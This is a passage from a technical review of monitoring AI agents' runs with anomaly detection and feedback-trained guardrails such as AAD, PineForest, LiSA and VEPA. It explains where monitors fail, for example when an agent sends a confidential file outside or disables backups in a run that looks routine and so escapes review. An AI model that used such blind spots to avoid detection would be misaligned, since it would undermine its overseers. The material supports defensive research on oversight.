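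The same arithmetic can hide a concerning run. Suppose A belongs to the nightly job, and B is another agent's run that also rewrites thousands of files at night but switches off the backups first. B shares A's edges for the hour and the number of files, so it drops in the ranking when the reviewer approves A. If the reviewer has time for only one more run, they read C, and the mistake goes uncorrected because nobody labels B. Only edges where B's path differs from A's can separate the two, and there may be hardly any such edges if no feature records whether the backups are on.

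Both effects appeared in a test at Microsoft with a real analyst. In *Detecting Cyber Attacks Using Anomaly Detection with Explanations and Expert Feedback*, Siddiqui, Stokes and colleagues applied the linear-loss update to two weeks of network activity from more than two million computers. They described each half hour of a computer's activity by 23 counts, such as failed logins, which gave about 300 million records. The analyst could investigate about 20 records a week, and the researchers updated the weights after each batch.

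In the first batch, the analyst confirmed 1 attack and rejected 11 false alarms. The second batch had 9 attacks and 4 false alarms, and the third had 20 attacks and no false alarms. But all the attacks were attempts to guess passwords for remote access to a computer, because the analyst's labels had filled the list with events nearly identical to the first attack.

To find something else, the researchers went back to the original forest and labelled all the known attacks as false alarms. The password guessing disappeared from the top of the list. The next three batches contained 0, 1 and 2 attacks among 53 records with a clear verdict, and they revealed a different activity, scanning the network for open ports. The test shows that about a dozen verdicts can steer a search through 300 million records toward or away from a kind of activity. It can't show how much feedback improved the total,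 because the researchers did not report what the original ranking would have produced over the same number of reviews.

A monitor for agents would get mostly harmless labels, since concerning runs are rare. Siddiqui and colleagues (2018) compared harmless and concerning labels on benchmarks and found that harmless labels alone were generally better than no feedback. Concerning labels alone sometimes started more slowly, because the program has to find a concerning case before it can learn from one, but later overtook harmless labels. On a collection of spam emails, concerning labels alone did better than both kinds together. They think this is because anomalies often come in clusters, so finding one leads to the next.

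### A test on staged attacks

The 2018 paper also tested the update on computer-security data from a DARPA exercise. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, attacked three computers over three to five days while ordinary work continued. The detector ranked "entities" (processes, files and network connections) to find those involved in the attack.

Each of the 20 views, or sets of statistics, covered one of these three types. The experts who defined the views did not know which ones would be useful. The researchers built 100 trees for each view and combined them into one forest of 2,000 trees, so feedback could also raise or lower the influence of whole views.

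The table gives the average number of reviews until the first malicious entity.

| | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 137,000 | 372,000 | 78,000 |
| Malicious entities | 42 | 51 | 51 |
| Reviews without feedback | 42.7 | 61.8 | 41.4 |
| Reviews with linear loss | 2.7 | 8.1 | 21 |
| Reviews with log-likelihood loss | 12.9 | 32.2 | 20.6 |

Even without feedback, the forest was far better than chance. On Host 1, picking entities at random would take about 3,200 reviews on average to reach a malicious one, while the forest took 42.7. Feedback with linear loss reduced this to 2.7. The figures without feedback varied widely between repetitions on the first two hosts, so the exact size of the improvement there is uncertain.

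Every label before the first discovery marks an item as harmless, so the whole saving came from these rejections, which averaged fewer than two on Host 1. One possible reason so few rejections helped is that each view covered only one type of entity. Rejecting an unusual file would then lower the scores of many other files without changing the scores of any processes. If so, part of the gain came from moving quickly from one type to another, and a monitor whose runs all pass through the same trees might gain less.

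The researchers simulated the analyst. After the exercise, the red team described what it had done, and a program used that description to answer every query correctly. A real analyst would have needed time for each entity and would have made some mistakes.

The detector also missed most of the malicious entities, finding roughly a dozen or fewer on each host even after 500 reviews. Siddiqui and colleagues expected this, because many of the entities in an attack "behave quite normally". They see the tool as a way to give analysts a starting point for tracing the rest of the attack by other means. That could work for agents too. After finding one concerning run, an investigator could look up everything else the same agent did that day.

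### Harmful runs that look ordinary

Initial scores don't help if every step of a harmful operation looks ordinary. Suppose an agent sends one confidential file to an outsider during a task that looks, in the monitor's features, like 5,000 routine runs on the same day. The run's paths through the trees are long, so it starts far down the list. Reviewers never read it, and each time they approve a similar routine run, its score drops further.

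If someone finds the harmful run, perhaps through a complaint, and labels it concerning, the label also raises the scores of the 5,000 routine runs because they cross the same edges. Reading them all at 200 reviews a day would take 25 days, and by then the reviewers' rejections would have lowered all their scores again. More feedback cannot solve this unless engineers add a feature that distinguishes the harmful run, such as who received the file.

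Evidence from agents suggests that this is common for monitors that see only counts and similar data. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, studied attacks that alter what an agent sends to a tool or what the tool returns. These attacks mostly change a session's content rather than its structure. Zavrak trained detectors on labelled sessions and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 for guessing).

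Detectors given only the names of the tools the agent called, the length of the responses and a numeric code for the arguments reached about 0.64, whatever their design. With embeddings of the tools' input and output text, they exceeded 0.89. The best result, 0.975, came from ordinary tree-based classifiers on embeddings pooled over the session. So trees can work well on agents' runs if the features contain the right information and there are enough labels.

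These detectors learned from 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions, all labelled, which is much easier than learning from a reviewer's 100 verdicts. All the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise that one model's style.

Zavrak also found a problem that could affect monitors trained on feedback. When the same tasks appeared in both training and test data, the detector without text seemed to reach 0.90, but it had largely memorised which tools belonged to which task. On new tasks it reached only 0.64. A monitor could likewise appear to work well while its agents repeat familiar tasks, then do badly when they get new ones.

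### Replacing trees, limiting a label's reach and changing the features

PineForest, another method that Kornilov and colleagues describe alongside AAD, has no weights and instead uses the reviewer's labels to discard whole trees. It rates each tree by subtracting the summed depth of the concerning runs from the summed depth of the harmless ones. With one run of each kind, a tree that puts the harmless run at depth 9 and the concerning one at depth 3 is rated 6. A tree that puts them at depths 5 and 7 is rated −2 and is likely to be discarded. PineForest may discard as many as 90% of the trees it has built, but it keeps growing new ones, so it can find useful cuts that the first forest lacked, which AAD cannot do.

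*Supernova scores for active anomaly detection* (2026) describes a version of PineForest in which the expert can also answer "unknown", and the program leaves that object out of training. This seems a sensible option for monitoring agents, since a reviewer who has to guess may teach the monitor something false. The paper also reports that starting with as few as ten labelled examples can speed up the search considerably.

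Lochner and Bassett (2020), in *Astronomaly*, limit how far a label's effect can spread. An astronomer rates some objects from 0 to 5 for interest, and a second model predicts ratings for the rest. The program multiplies each object's original anomaly score by a factor that depends on the predicted rating and the distance to the nearest rated object. At an object rated 0, the factor is 0.1. If the predicted rating stays at 0, the factor rises to about 0.63 at half the average distance and 0.95 at the average distance. Objects far from any rated object keep their original scores. In an agent monitor, a harmless label would therefore be less likely to push a distant concerning run down the ranking. In tests on galaxy images and simulated data, the method roughly doubled the number of interesting objects among the first 100 an astronomer viewed.

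But limiting how far each label reaches may leave unwanted objects with high scores. Sreejith and Nichol (2026), in *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks*, used three methods, each with 100 labels, to search for variable stars among 430,431 records of stars' brightness. PineForest found 78 and Astronomaly 38. Protege, a successor to Astronomaly that predicts how interesting an object is directly from the ratings, found 83. Of the next 100 objects that Astronomaly recommended, 97 were artefacts, such as camera faults. Its labels may not have reached far enough to lower the scores of all the different kinds of artefact.

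On galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope, the order changed. PineForest found 70 merging or disturbed galaxies, Astronomaly 29 and Protege 19. The comparison did not include AAD. A company choosing a method for its agents' runs would have to test it on its own data, because a good result on one kind of data is weak evidence of how the method will do on another.

One-class methods use a boundary instead of trees. Support vector data description (SVDD) fits the smallest sphere that contains most of the data, and a run's score is its distance from the centre. In semi-supervised versions, harmless labels move the boundary outward to include a run, and concerning labels move it inward to exclude one. In 2016, Das and colleagues compared AAD with a semi-supervised method of this kind. The semi-supervised method found more of some clustered anomalies, but the available program needed a table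 with an entry for every pair of records, so the researchers could test it only on small data sets. For 100,000 runs, the table would have 10 billion entries.

Deep versions add a neural network that turns each record into a point before the program measures its distance from the centre. Deep SAD (deep semi-supervised anomaly detection) trains this network on both unlabelled and labelled data. Training moves unlabelled records and those labelled harmless towards the centre, because their loss is the squared distance from it, D², and moves records labelled concerning away, because their loss is 1/D².

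With Deep SAD, a label changes the features as well as their weights. If the raw record includes a file's recipient, the network could in principle learn to use it, even if no engineer had made it a feature. However, the network has to learn far more from the same few labels, and it is harder to trace which other runs a label has affected. Das and colleagues note in the HiLAD paper that the gains from deep methods can be small on ordinary tables of numbers compared with images and other complex raw data. Agents' runs contain both counts and long texts, and it is an open question which method suits them better.

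### Feedback in use: the Fink astronomy system

Astronomers now use these methods routinely. *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019) adapted AAD to astronomical objects that change over time. *SNAD* (2026), an overview of the project of that name, presents AAD and PineForest as the project's two feedback methods.

The clearest recent example is Fink, a service that receives alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility. The facility's survey photographs the sky repeatedly and reports any changes. *Anomaly detection in Fink* (Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the service's first year of anomaly detection and a later experiment with feedback. The system reduces each object's changing brightness to 26 numbers, ranks the night's alerts with isolation forests, and sends the ten strangest to astronomers through Slack and Telegram.

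On Telegram, people can react to an alert with a thumbs up for an anomaly or a thumbs down for an ordinary object. By 27 January 2026, 31 volunteers had given 789 reactions to alerts in red light and 744 to alerts in green light. The team periodically retrains a separate forest on these reactions with AAD.

To see the effect, Pruzhinskaya and colleagues looked at eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that regularly pass in front of each other. The brightness of these pairs changes sharply, so a detector may flag them as anomalies, but they are well understood. They were the only class that had enough reactions and that all the volunteers consistently called ordinary. After retraining, they moved down the ranking and most dropped out of the top group.

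The result shows that AAD can incorporate real people's verdicts on live data. It is weaker evidence that those verdicts affect the scores of other alerts, because the comparison apparently used the same alerts that the volunteers labelled. A stronger test would use eclipsing binaries that nobody had seen, and check whether any interesting objects dropped in the ranking with them.

For most other classes, the volunteers disagreed. Dwarf novae, double stars that flare up occasionally, were the most common class both among the alerts marked as anomalies and among those marked as ordinary. A forest trained on everybody's reactions therefore receives opposite labels for nearly identical objects. Under the linear loss, such labels would cancel out exactly and leave the weights unchanged. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues now plan a separate model for each expert. Astronomers can each keep their own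 list of interesting stars, but a company's overseers usually have to agree on one definition of an anomaly before the monitor can learn it.

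## Language-model monitors that learn from corrections

A reviewer who rejects an alert usually knows why, but a detector built from decision trees can use only the verdict. A monitor built from a language model can also read the reviewer's explanation, such as that agents may delete old branches on a certain server because the team backs it up every hour. Such a monitor judges each action against a set of written policies. Corrections change the policies but not the model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets. Changing the policy can be enough to change the monitor's verdict. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pass a run under one policy and object to the same run under another.

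As in active anomaly detection, a few human verdicts on single cases change how the monitor treats many others. But these monitors do not rank runs by how unusual they are, and in most designs nobody chooses which cases to label, because the labels come from users' complaints about decisions. In real use, most complaints would probably push the monitor towards allowing more, since users notice at once when it blocks something they wanted, while an action it should have blocked may go unnoticed for months.

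### How LiSA turns reports into policies

LiSA, short for Lifelong Safety Adaptation, is a guardrail that Kim and colleagues released in May 2026. A small, fast language model allows or refuses each action, and users report its mistakes. At the end of each day, a stronger model reads the new reports and writes up to three broad policies, each with a recommended verdict. One policy from the tests allowed people in confidential jobs to share general or public information. Software then groups policies with similar meanings, keeps the most typical wording from each group, and adds up the evidence for the policies in that group.

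Broad policies are useful when reports are scarce, because a single sentence can cover many cases that nobody has reported, but it can also cover cases it shouldn't. Suppose a team reports five wrongly refused branch deletions, and LiSA produces a policy that agents may delete old branches. All five deletions were on programmers' own machines, but the policy doesn't include that restriction. A week later, an agent deletes branches on the shared server that a colleague still needed.

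LiSA deals with this by grouping the reported cases themselves and looking for groups that contain both verdicts. For each mixed group, it creates a local rule for each verdict, listing the details on which the two sides differ. In the branch example, the detail would be where the branches were stored. One group from the tests involved telling others which lecture a friend had attended, which was acceptable for a public lecture but not for a meeting of a fringe group.

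LiSA writes local rules only for mixed groups because splitting a policy can correct only its exceptions. If a policy covers a share p of all actions, and a minority share m of those need the opposite verdict, splitting it can correct at most p × m of all decisions. That limit is 2% for a policy that covers 10% of actions and is wrong about a fifth of them, and zero for a policy with no exceptions.

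For each new action, LiSA looks up at most two broad policies and two local rules with a similar meaning, along with a few similar past cases. The small model has to state whether each policy or rule applies before it gives its verdict. If LiSA finds no usable policy or rule, the model decides as it would without LiSA.

### How much evidence a policy needs

One mistaken report could produce a policy that affects hundreds of later decisions. LiSA therefore has an evidence gate, which lets a learned policy take effect only after enough consistent labels support it. For each broad policy, LiSA counts the supporting labels, s, and the contradicting labels, c.

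Let θ be the policy's unknown accuracy on future cases. If all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely before any labels arrive, then after the labels θ follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, which narrows as labels accumulate. LiSA applies the policy only if the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value that θ exceeds with 95% probability, reaches a threshold.

With s supporting labels and no contradictions, the probability that θ lies below x is x^(s + 1), so the 5% quantile is 0.05^(1 / (s + 1)). If the threshold is 0.8, 12 supporting labels are just too few, because the quantile is 0.05^(1/13) = 0.794. A thirteenth label raises the quantile to 0.05^(1/14) = 0.807, and the policy takes effect.

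| Supporting labels | Contradicting labels | 5% quantile | Passes at 0.55 | Passes at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | no | no |
| 5 | 0 | 0.61 | yes | no |
| 12 | 0 | 0.79 | yes | no |
| 13 | 0 | 0.81 | yes | yes |
| 13 | 1 | 0.72 | yes | no |
| 20 | 1 | 0.80 | yes | yes |

A gate based on plain accuracy, s / (s + c), where s counts supporting labels and c counts contradicting ones, would give a policy with one supporting label and no contradictions the same perfect score as a policy with 13 and none. Kim and colleagues use a default threshold of 0.55, which they recommend only as a starting point. To meet it, a policy needs five supporting labels, or seven if there is one contradiction. LiSA also accepts different thresholds for policies that allow and policies that refuse, but the tests did not show whether this gives control over the two kinds of error.

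A strict gate can be slow. In the company with 100,000 runs a day, suppose that one type of behaviour accounts for two of the 20 concerning runs. If the reviewers find 18 of the 20 each day, they will collect 13 labels for this type in about a week. If they find only three or four, it will take more than five weeks. (The gate can also slow the removal of an established policy after the overseers change their definition, because the old supporting labels still count.)

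Reviewers' mistakes limit how high the threshold can be set. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, even a perfect policy gets about one contradiction for every four supporting labels. Its 5% quantile would then usually stay below 0.8, no matter how many labels it received. With a threshold of 0.55, the same policy could pass with 11 supporting labels and three contradictions.

LiSA's counts are also cruder than the formula assumes, because each new policy starts with counts from all of the day's reports, whatever their subject. If 13 of the day's 14 reports are about wrongful refusals, every new policy that allows something starts with 13 supporting labels and one contradiction, even if only one report was relevant to it. LiSA does not apply the gate to local rules. Kim and colleagues argue that a gate would suppress the warnings these rules are meant to give, so the model receives each rule's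 counts and determines how much they matter.

### LiSA's results with correct and wrong reports

Kim and colleagues simulated up to ten days of use with 50 or 60 cases a day. Two of their benchmarks cover sharing private information, and a third covers harmful behaviour by agents. After each day, LiSA received a report on every case it had got wrong, and the researchers then tested it on cases it never learned from. Each score below is the average of the F1 for refusing and the F1 for allowing.

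Kim and colleagues compared LiSA with three other kinds of memory. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) keeps a list of safety checks for each type of action. One language model revises the list, and a second deletes checks that are redundant or wrong and carries out the rest. Synapse stores corrected cases and retrieves similar ones. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons from attempts that an agent has itself judged as successes or failures, to help the agent do its tasks better. A guardrail that receives feedback only on its mistakes has no successes to learn from, so Kim and colleagues reduced ReasoningBank to a store of broad policies without local rules or a gate. Its scores therefore measure the performance of broad policies alone, not of the original system.

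| | Correct reports | 10% of labels flipped | 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| ReasoningBank (cut down) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

Broad policies did much better than stored cases when the reports were correct, but slightly worse when a fifth of the labels were flipped. A wrong label that becomes a policy affects many later decisions, while a wrong stored case mostly affects decisions about very similar cases.

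With correct reports, removing LiSA's local rules lowered its score to 0.931, and removing the gate as well lowered it to 0.925. Removing only the gate barely changed the average (0.959) but roughly doubled the variation between repetitions. The gate mattered far more when 20% of the labels were wrong. LiSA scored 0.917 with it, 0.854 without it, and 0.883 with a gate based on plain accuracy.

The model that writes the policies matters about as much as the quality of the labels. When the small model wrote the policies from correctly labeled reports, LiSA scored 0.915, almost the same as when the stronger model wrote them with a fifth of the labels wrong. A company can probably afford the stronger model for this step, because it runs at most once a day and not once per action.

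The noise test was milder than real complaints might be. Every report concerned a real mistake, so a flipped label only matched the monitor's wrong verdict. No simulated user complained about a correct decision, as an impatient programmer might well do. The errors were also independent. If a whole team misunderstands a policy in the same way, 13 wrong labels will pass the gate as easily as 13 correct ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be late, correlated or systematically wrong.

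### VEPA's executable rules

VEPA, which Nguyen and colleagues released in October 2026, replaces written policies with executable rules. A language model still reads each action and fills in the eight-field form, or typed event, but ordinary code then makes the decision. Each rule consists of conditions on the fields and a verdict. If no rule applies, VEPA abstains and a language-model judge can take over.

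VEPA starts without any rules and revises them after each batch of labels:

1. A strong language model studies the mistakes and proposes an edit. It can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
2. A conflict checker looks for any possible event that would match two rules with opposite verdicts. If it finds one, it rejects the edit and returns the event to the language model as a counterexample.
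3. A regression test runs the edited rules on stored events that the old rules decided correctly. VEPA also measures how many of the old mistakes the edit repairs.
4. After up to 30 proposals, VEPA chooses the best set of rules.
5. An evidence gate decides which of the chosen rules may take effect.

Suppose VEPA already refuses to send confidential data outside the company. After a complaint about another case, the language model proposes a rule allowing any action whose purpose is to share a report with the team. Both rules would apply to the agent that published a confidential outage report on a public website so that its team could read it. The checker can detect this conflict before any agent tries such an action, because every field has a fixed list of values and the program can compare the rules' conditions directly. The language model might then limit the new rule to recipients inside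 the company. LiSA has no equivalent check, so two contradictory policies can remain in its memory until both are retrieved for the same action.

VEPA can adopt an update even if the regression test shows that it spoils some correct decisions. It gives each candidate one score for repairing mistakes and another for preserving correct decisions, then picks the candidate whose lower score is highest. A candidate with scores of 0.95 and 0.70 would lose to one with 0.80 and 0.85. In a test that mixed three benchmarks, VEPA's updates spoiled 3.8% of previously correct decisions, compared with 8.5% for LiSA and 7.5% for AGrail.

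VEPA's evidence gate estimates a rule's error rate and lets the rule take effect if the median estimate is 5% or less. With no contradictions, this takes 13 supporting labels, which matches the LiSA example only by a coincidence of the settings. LiSA's gate at 0.8 requires a 95% chance that a policy is right at least 80% of the time, while VEPA's requires at least even odds that it is right at least 95% of the time. Contradictions raise the requirement more in VEPA than in LiSA. In VEPA, one contradiction raises it to about 32 supporting labels, and two raise it to about 51.

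VEPA also counts the evidence about each rule more carefully than LiSA does. It counts a label for or against a rule only if the labeled event matches the rule, and it recounts whenever the rule changes. But it also counts the labels that led the language model to write the rule, which makes new rules look better supported than they are. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a stricter system could count only labels that arrive after the rule was written, though rules would then take longer to start working.

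A rule can allow an action by mistake when information is missing. For example, a rule that allows an upload whenever the recipient is not external also allows one when the recipient is unknown, because "unknown" is not "external". To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues instruct the language model to exclude "unknown" by name in such rules.

### VEPA's results

The three benchmarks contain 3,293 recorded cases of agent activity, covering problems such as leaked data, unsafe changes to systems and misleading tools. In each round, VEPA judged new cases, received the correct verdicts for a random half of them, and updated its rules. On the mixed stream, it finished with an F1 of about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for LiSA and 0.78 for AGrail. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random, VEPA scored about 0.81, AGrail 0.77 and LiSA 0.76. VEPA also scored slightly higher than the others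 in a test with deliberately false feedback.

These scores count only the events that VEPA's active rules covered. Coverage grew over time and reached about 80%, 89% and 88% when the researchers ran the three benchmarks separately. Every system was scored on the same events, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the figure of 0.86 does not describe all of the traffic. The uncovered events are probably harder, since rules take effect where labels are plentiful and agree. Nguyen and colleagues also tested VEPA on the whole stream, with a language model deciding the events that the rules did not cover, and this combination still did best.

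Four of VEPA's eight authors had also worked on LiSA, so they presumably knew how to set it up well. But LiSA scored 0.80 in VEPA's tests and 0.962 in its own. The benchmarks were different, and the scores in VEPA's tests include early rounds, when the systems had learned little. A company could not predict from either figure how well LiSA would monitor its own agents.

Part of VEPA's advantage may come from the typed events, because RIPPER, a rule-learning program from 1995, used the same events and scored 0.79 on the mixed stream, almost level with LiSA. When the researchers revealed only 5% of the verdicts (about 165 labels if the stream used every case), RIPPER and LiSA both scored 0.74 and VEPA scored 0.79. That lead is only slightly larger than the variation between repetitions. Over a longer stream of 30 rounds, VEPA led LiSA by 0.04, less than the variation between repetitions.

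Nguyen and colleagues also removed parts of VEPA, this time scoring it on all events and counting every abstention as an error. Removing the verifier, which checks that rules are valid and don't conflict, lowered F1 by 0.13. Using a simpler search that kept only the latest candidate lowered it by 0.04, and removing the evidence gate lowered it by 0.03. The gate's effect may be small partly because of the scoring. Without the gate, more rules take effect, so VEPA abstains less often, which can offset some of the extra mistakes.

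### Written policies or executable rules

Written policies can express standards that no one could reduce to a form. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives an example from a test with airline service agents: "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it". Someone has to judge what counts as an explicit request, and a "compensation requested" field would only move that judgment to whoever fills in the form. The paper recommends executable rules wherever feasible and language models for the rest.

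Executable rules are more predictable. *LPG* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a fast guardrail, one that answers without reasoning first, changed by up to 7.4 percentage points when the researchers reordered its list of policies. Overseers who add a policy on one subject might therefore change verdicts on another without knowing it. VEPA always gives the same verdict on the same form, and overseers can see which rule produced it. But the rules depend on the language model to fill in the form correctly. Whenever the model records a confidential outage report as public, the rules will let the report out.

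Companies that already have written policies must also translate them into rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) requires a rule for every relevant clause and a clause to justify every rule. A language model that sees only the finished rule describes it in ordinary words, and the software tests the translation by comparing this description with the original clause. Overseers could use the same method to read rules that a monitor has learned.

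Another option is to require a person to approve each learned rule. In *Agent Gym* (2026), an expert corrects an agent's work in plain language and a model turns the correction into a proposed rule. The rule takes effect only after it passes checks that run as code and a person approves it. LiSA and VEPA rely on the number of labels instead. Counting labels doesn't require anyone's attention, but a person can spot a badly worded rule after one label, while a gate based on label counts may need many contradictions to suppress it. For a company that learns a few rules a day, approving them seems like little extra work.

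A monitor can use both rules and written policies. Rules suit standards that depend on a few recorded facts, such as who may receive customer data, while written policies suit standards that depend on what a user meant. VEPA combined with a language-model judge already divides the work in roughly this way.

### Changing the policies or retraining the model

Corrections can also change the model's weights. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of update on a stream of 1,024 agent tasks. After each task, their system updated its written safety knowledge, which included prompts, lessons from past tasks and permissions. After the first 512 tasks, it also retrained a separate guard model on the accumulated feedback.

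| | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Written knowledge updated | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| Written knowledge updated and guard retrained | 14.0% | 76.1% |

The written updates brought most of the improvement, especially in completed tasks. Retraining could affect only the second half of the stream, where it lowered unsafe outcomes by 7.8 percentage points, a larger effect than the table shows. On 300 separate test tasks, however, the retrained guard left unsafe outcomes unchanged at 7.7%. A further round of training on the full stream reduced them to 5.7%. The benchmark supplied feedback after every task, so the study cannot show how well either kind of update would work with only a few verdicts from busy reviewers.

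Overseers can also read written updates and delete a bad policy without retraining the model. A retrained model needs no lookup or long prompt, but overseers cannot easily tell which correction caused a particular verdict.

### Evidence from live use

The results for LiSA, VEPA and SafeCoEvo come from benchmark streams, where the correct verdict is known and arrives on schedule. The live systems have real users and deadlines, but they do jobs other than monitoring agents. The best-documented is SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which updates a commercial guardrail from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Ming, Chen and colleagues described it in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (August 2026). Two of them work at Sangfor, and the lead author did the research as an intern there.

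The guardrail screens single requests and replies in chats, not the actions of agents. SESG updates it by retraining. When a new type of attack or harmful content gets through, Sangfor's security staff confirm it, describe it and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless variations. SESG checks these and keeps all those that the current guardrail misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus a sample of the easy ones. It trains a new model on these and the material from earlier rounds. The new version goes live if its F1 reaches 0.95 on the new threat and falls by no more than 0.05 on any earlier threat.

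An update takes 16 hours, or 24 if the model needs an extra stage of training, and about two hours of that is human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. That range appears to include model training time, so the saving in staff time is probably smaller than these figures suggest. From April to June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threat scenarios. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

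A scenario counts as closed when the new model passes Sangfor's test, but passing doesn't show that the attack no longer works. However, the test sets came mainly from customers' traffic, and the guardrail also scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on attacks that the team reproduced from other researchers' work. On misinformation about territorial claims, its F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.99. These scores don't show how many false alarms occur per day, which depends on how rare harmful requests are among Sangfor's customers.

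*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a production system that decides cases with executable rules, in roughly 600 lines of code. Human auditors were already reviewing every case, so the system needed no extra labeling. A typical update changes one or two rules in response to the day's errors, and the developers test it on past cases before using it. Over one week in April 2026, they added five rules for new patterns. The system avoids conflicts by applying its rules in a fixed order and stopping at the first decision. This is simpler than VEPA's checker, but it means the order of the rules can change the decision. Few companies could have people audit every run of their agents, so this system is better evidence about maintaining rules than about learning from scarce labels.

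SESG is closer to anomaly detection than LiSA or VEPA, because it also looks for threats that nobody has reported. It measures how far each conversation lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data and keeps those beyond the 99th percentile of distances within that data. It then groups similar conversations, and when a group reaches 30, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. The minimum size means staff don't have to read every unusual conversation, but it delays the discovery of rare harms. At two runs a day, the concerning behaviour in the earlier example would take 15 days to reach a reviewer this way, and it would never reach one if the runs looked ordinary.

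## Choosing which runs people review when labels are scarce

The reviewers in the running example can read 200 of the company's 100,000 daily runs, or one in 500. Which 200 they should read depends on whether the goal of labeling is to find concerning runs now, improve the anomaly score, or measure what the monitor is missing.

Suppose a reviewer has time for one more run today and can choose between three:

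- Run A has the highest score and looks just like 40 runs that reviewers have already called concerning. It is very likely concerning too, but its label would teach the monitor almost nothing.
- Run B has a middling score and comes from a new kind of task. It is probably harmless, but its label would change the scores of hundreds of similar runs that nobody has judged.
- Run C came up in a random draw from the whole day's traffic. It is almost certainly harmless, and the monitor already ranks it low. But only draws like this can show how many concerning runs lie among those that nobody reads.

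In active learning, a program chooses which cases people label. *Wisdom of the Contexts* (Calikus, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2021) contrasts methods meant to show the analyst as many anomalies as possible with methods that select cases near the boundary between two classes, to learn the boundary quickly. Neither is designed to measure what the monitor misses.

### Four selection rules

| Rule | Runs it picks | Best use | Main weakness |
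|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | the top of the ranking | finding concerning runs | returns to kinds that reviewers already know |
| Most uncertain | those near the cut-off | improving the score | unreliable while the monitor is still poor |
| Most diverse | those unlike each other | finding new kinds | spends reviews on harmless oddities |
| Random | any run, whatever its score | measuring misses | hardly ever finds a concerning run |

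When training a classifier, people usually label the cases the model is most uncertain about, because a label on a case it already gets right changes little. Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, point out two problems with this. Early on, the model may be so poor that its uncertainty estimates are misleading. And if labels are noisy, always picking the case the model gets most wrong will tend to select mislabeled cases.

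Disagreement between detectors is another sign of uncertainty. Calikus and colleagues use it to learn which detectors to trust. Each of their detectors compares a case with a different reference group, because heavy heating use, for example, is normal in winter but odd in summer. Their program asks people about likely anomalies that most detectors miss, and gives more weight to the few detectors that catch them. For agents, one detector might compare a run with the same team's other runs, and another might compare it with runs on the same type of task.

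### Why reading from the top also teaches

Das and colleagues argue that with isolation forests, finding anomalies and learning from labels conflict less than one might expect. In HiLAD, each leaf of the forest acts as a small detector, and the equal starting weights already put many anomalies near the top of the ranking. Because anomalies are rare, the boundary between them and harmless cases must also lie near the top, so high-scoring cases are often uncertain. Reviewing one either turns up a concerning case or yields a harmless label that helps place the boundary.

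In the running example, a perfect ranking would put the boundary just below rank 20. Reviewers who read from the top would reach it in the first tenth of their day's work.

Das and colleagues also estimate how many labels it takes to learn the boundary. Let p be the chance that a query finds an anomaly under the starting weights, δ the accepted risk of failure, and σ the spread of the anomalies around their typical direction. The number of labels grows at most in proportion to

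log(1/σ) × (1/p) × log(1/δ).

If the starting detector is half as good at finding anomalies, learning takes about twice as many labels, because the search has to find at least one anomaly at each of several trial positions. If each query has probability p of finding an anomaly, the chance of finding none in n queries is (1 − p)^n. A 95% chance of finding at least one takes 29 queries when p is 10% and 149 when p is 2%. Random draws in the running example have a p of 0.02% and would need about 15,000.

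A further result is that a detector whose weights change after each label needs no more labels than it would with fixed weights, as long as no update moves the weights further from the right ones.

The proof covers only two detectors, whereas a real forest has thousands of leaves. It also makes strong assumptions: scores spread evenly around a circle, all anomalies cluster around a single direction, and every label is correct. With its condition on updates, the proof comes close to assuming its conclusion. I would use the result to explain why good starting weights matter so much, not to calculate a label budget.

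One of HiLAD's own tests shows where the argument fails. Das and colleagues counted only one class of anomaly in a yeast protein data set as interesting, and HiLAD quickly found a cluster of them. The rest were scattered among harmless cases, so labelling one did not help find others, and each harmless label lowered the ranking of nearby cases. The forest without feedback eventually overtook HiLAD.

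### When every find is of the same kind

Reviewing the highest-ranked runs first can fill the list with copies of one problem, as happened with the password guessing in Microsoft's test. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, measured this effect in accounting. They used Deep SAD on a synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries, with 850 anomalies of eight kinds. In each of four rounds, a simulated auditor with perfect knowledge reviewed the top 25 entries, and they retrained the program on the verdicts.

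| First 100 reviews, average of three repetitions | Anomalies found | Kinds found (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | 40.0 | 2.7 |
| Retrained without the labels | 40.3 | 3.3 |
| Retrained with the labels | 68.3 | 3.0 |

Feedback greatly increased the number of anomalies found but barely increased the number of kinds. In each repetition, a single kind made up between 79% and 91% of the finds, and four of the eight kinds never reached the auditor. The evidence comes from one artificial ledger, and Gronewald and colleagues do not generalise from it, but it agrees with what happened with a real analyst at Microsoft.

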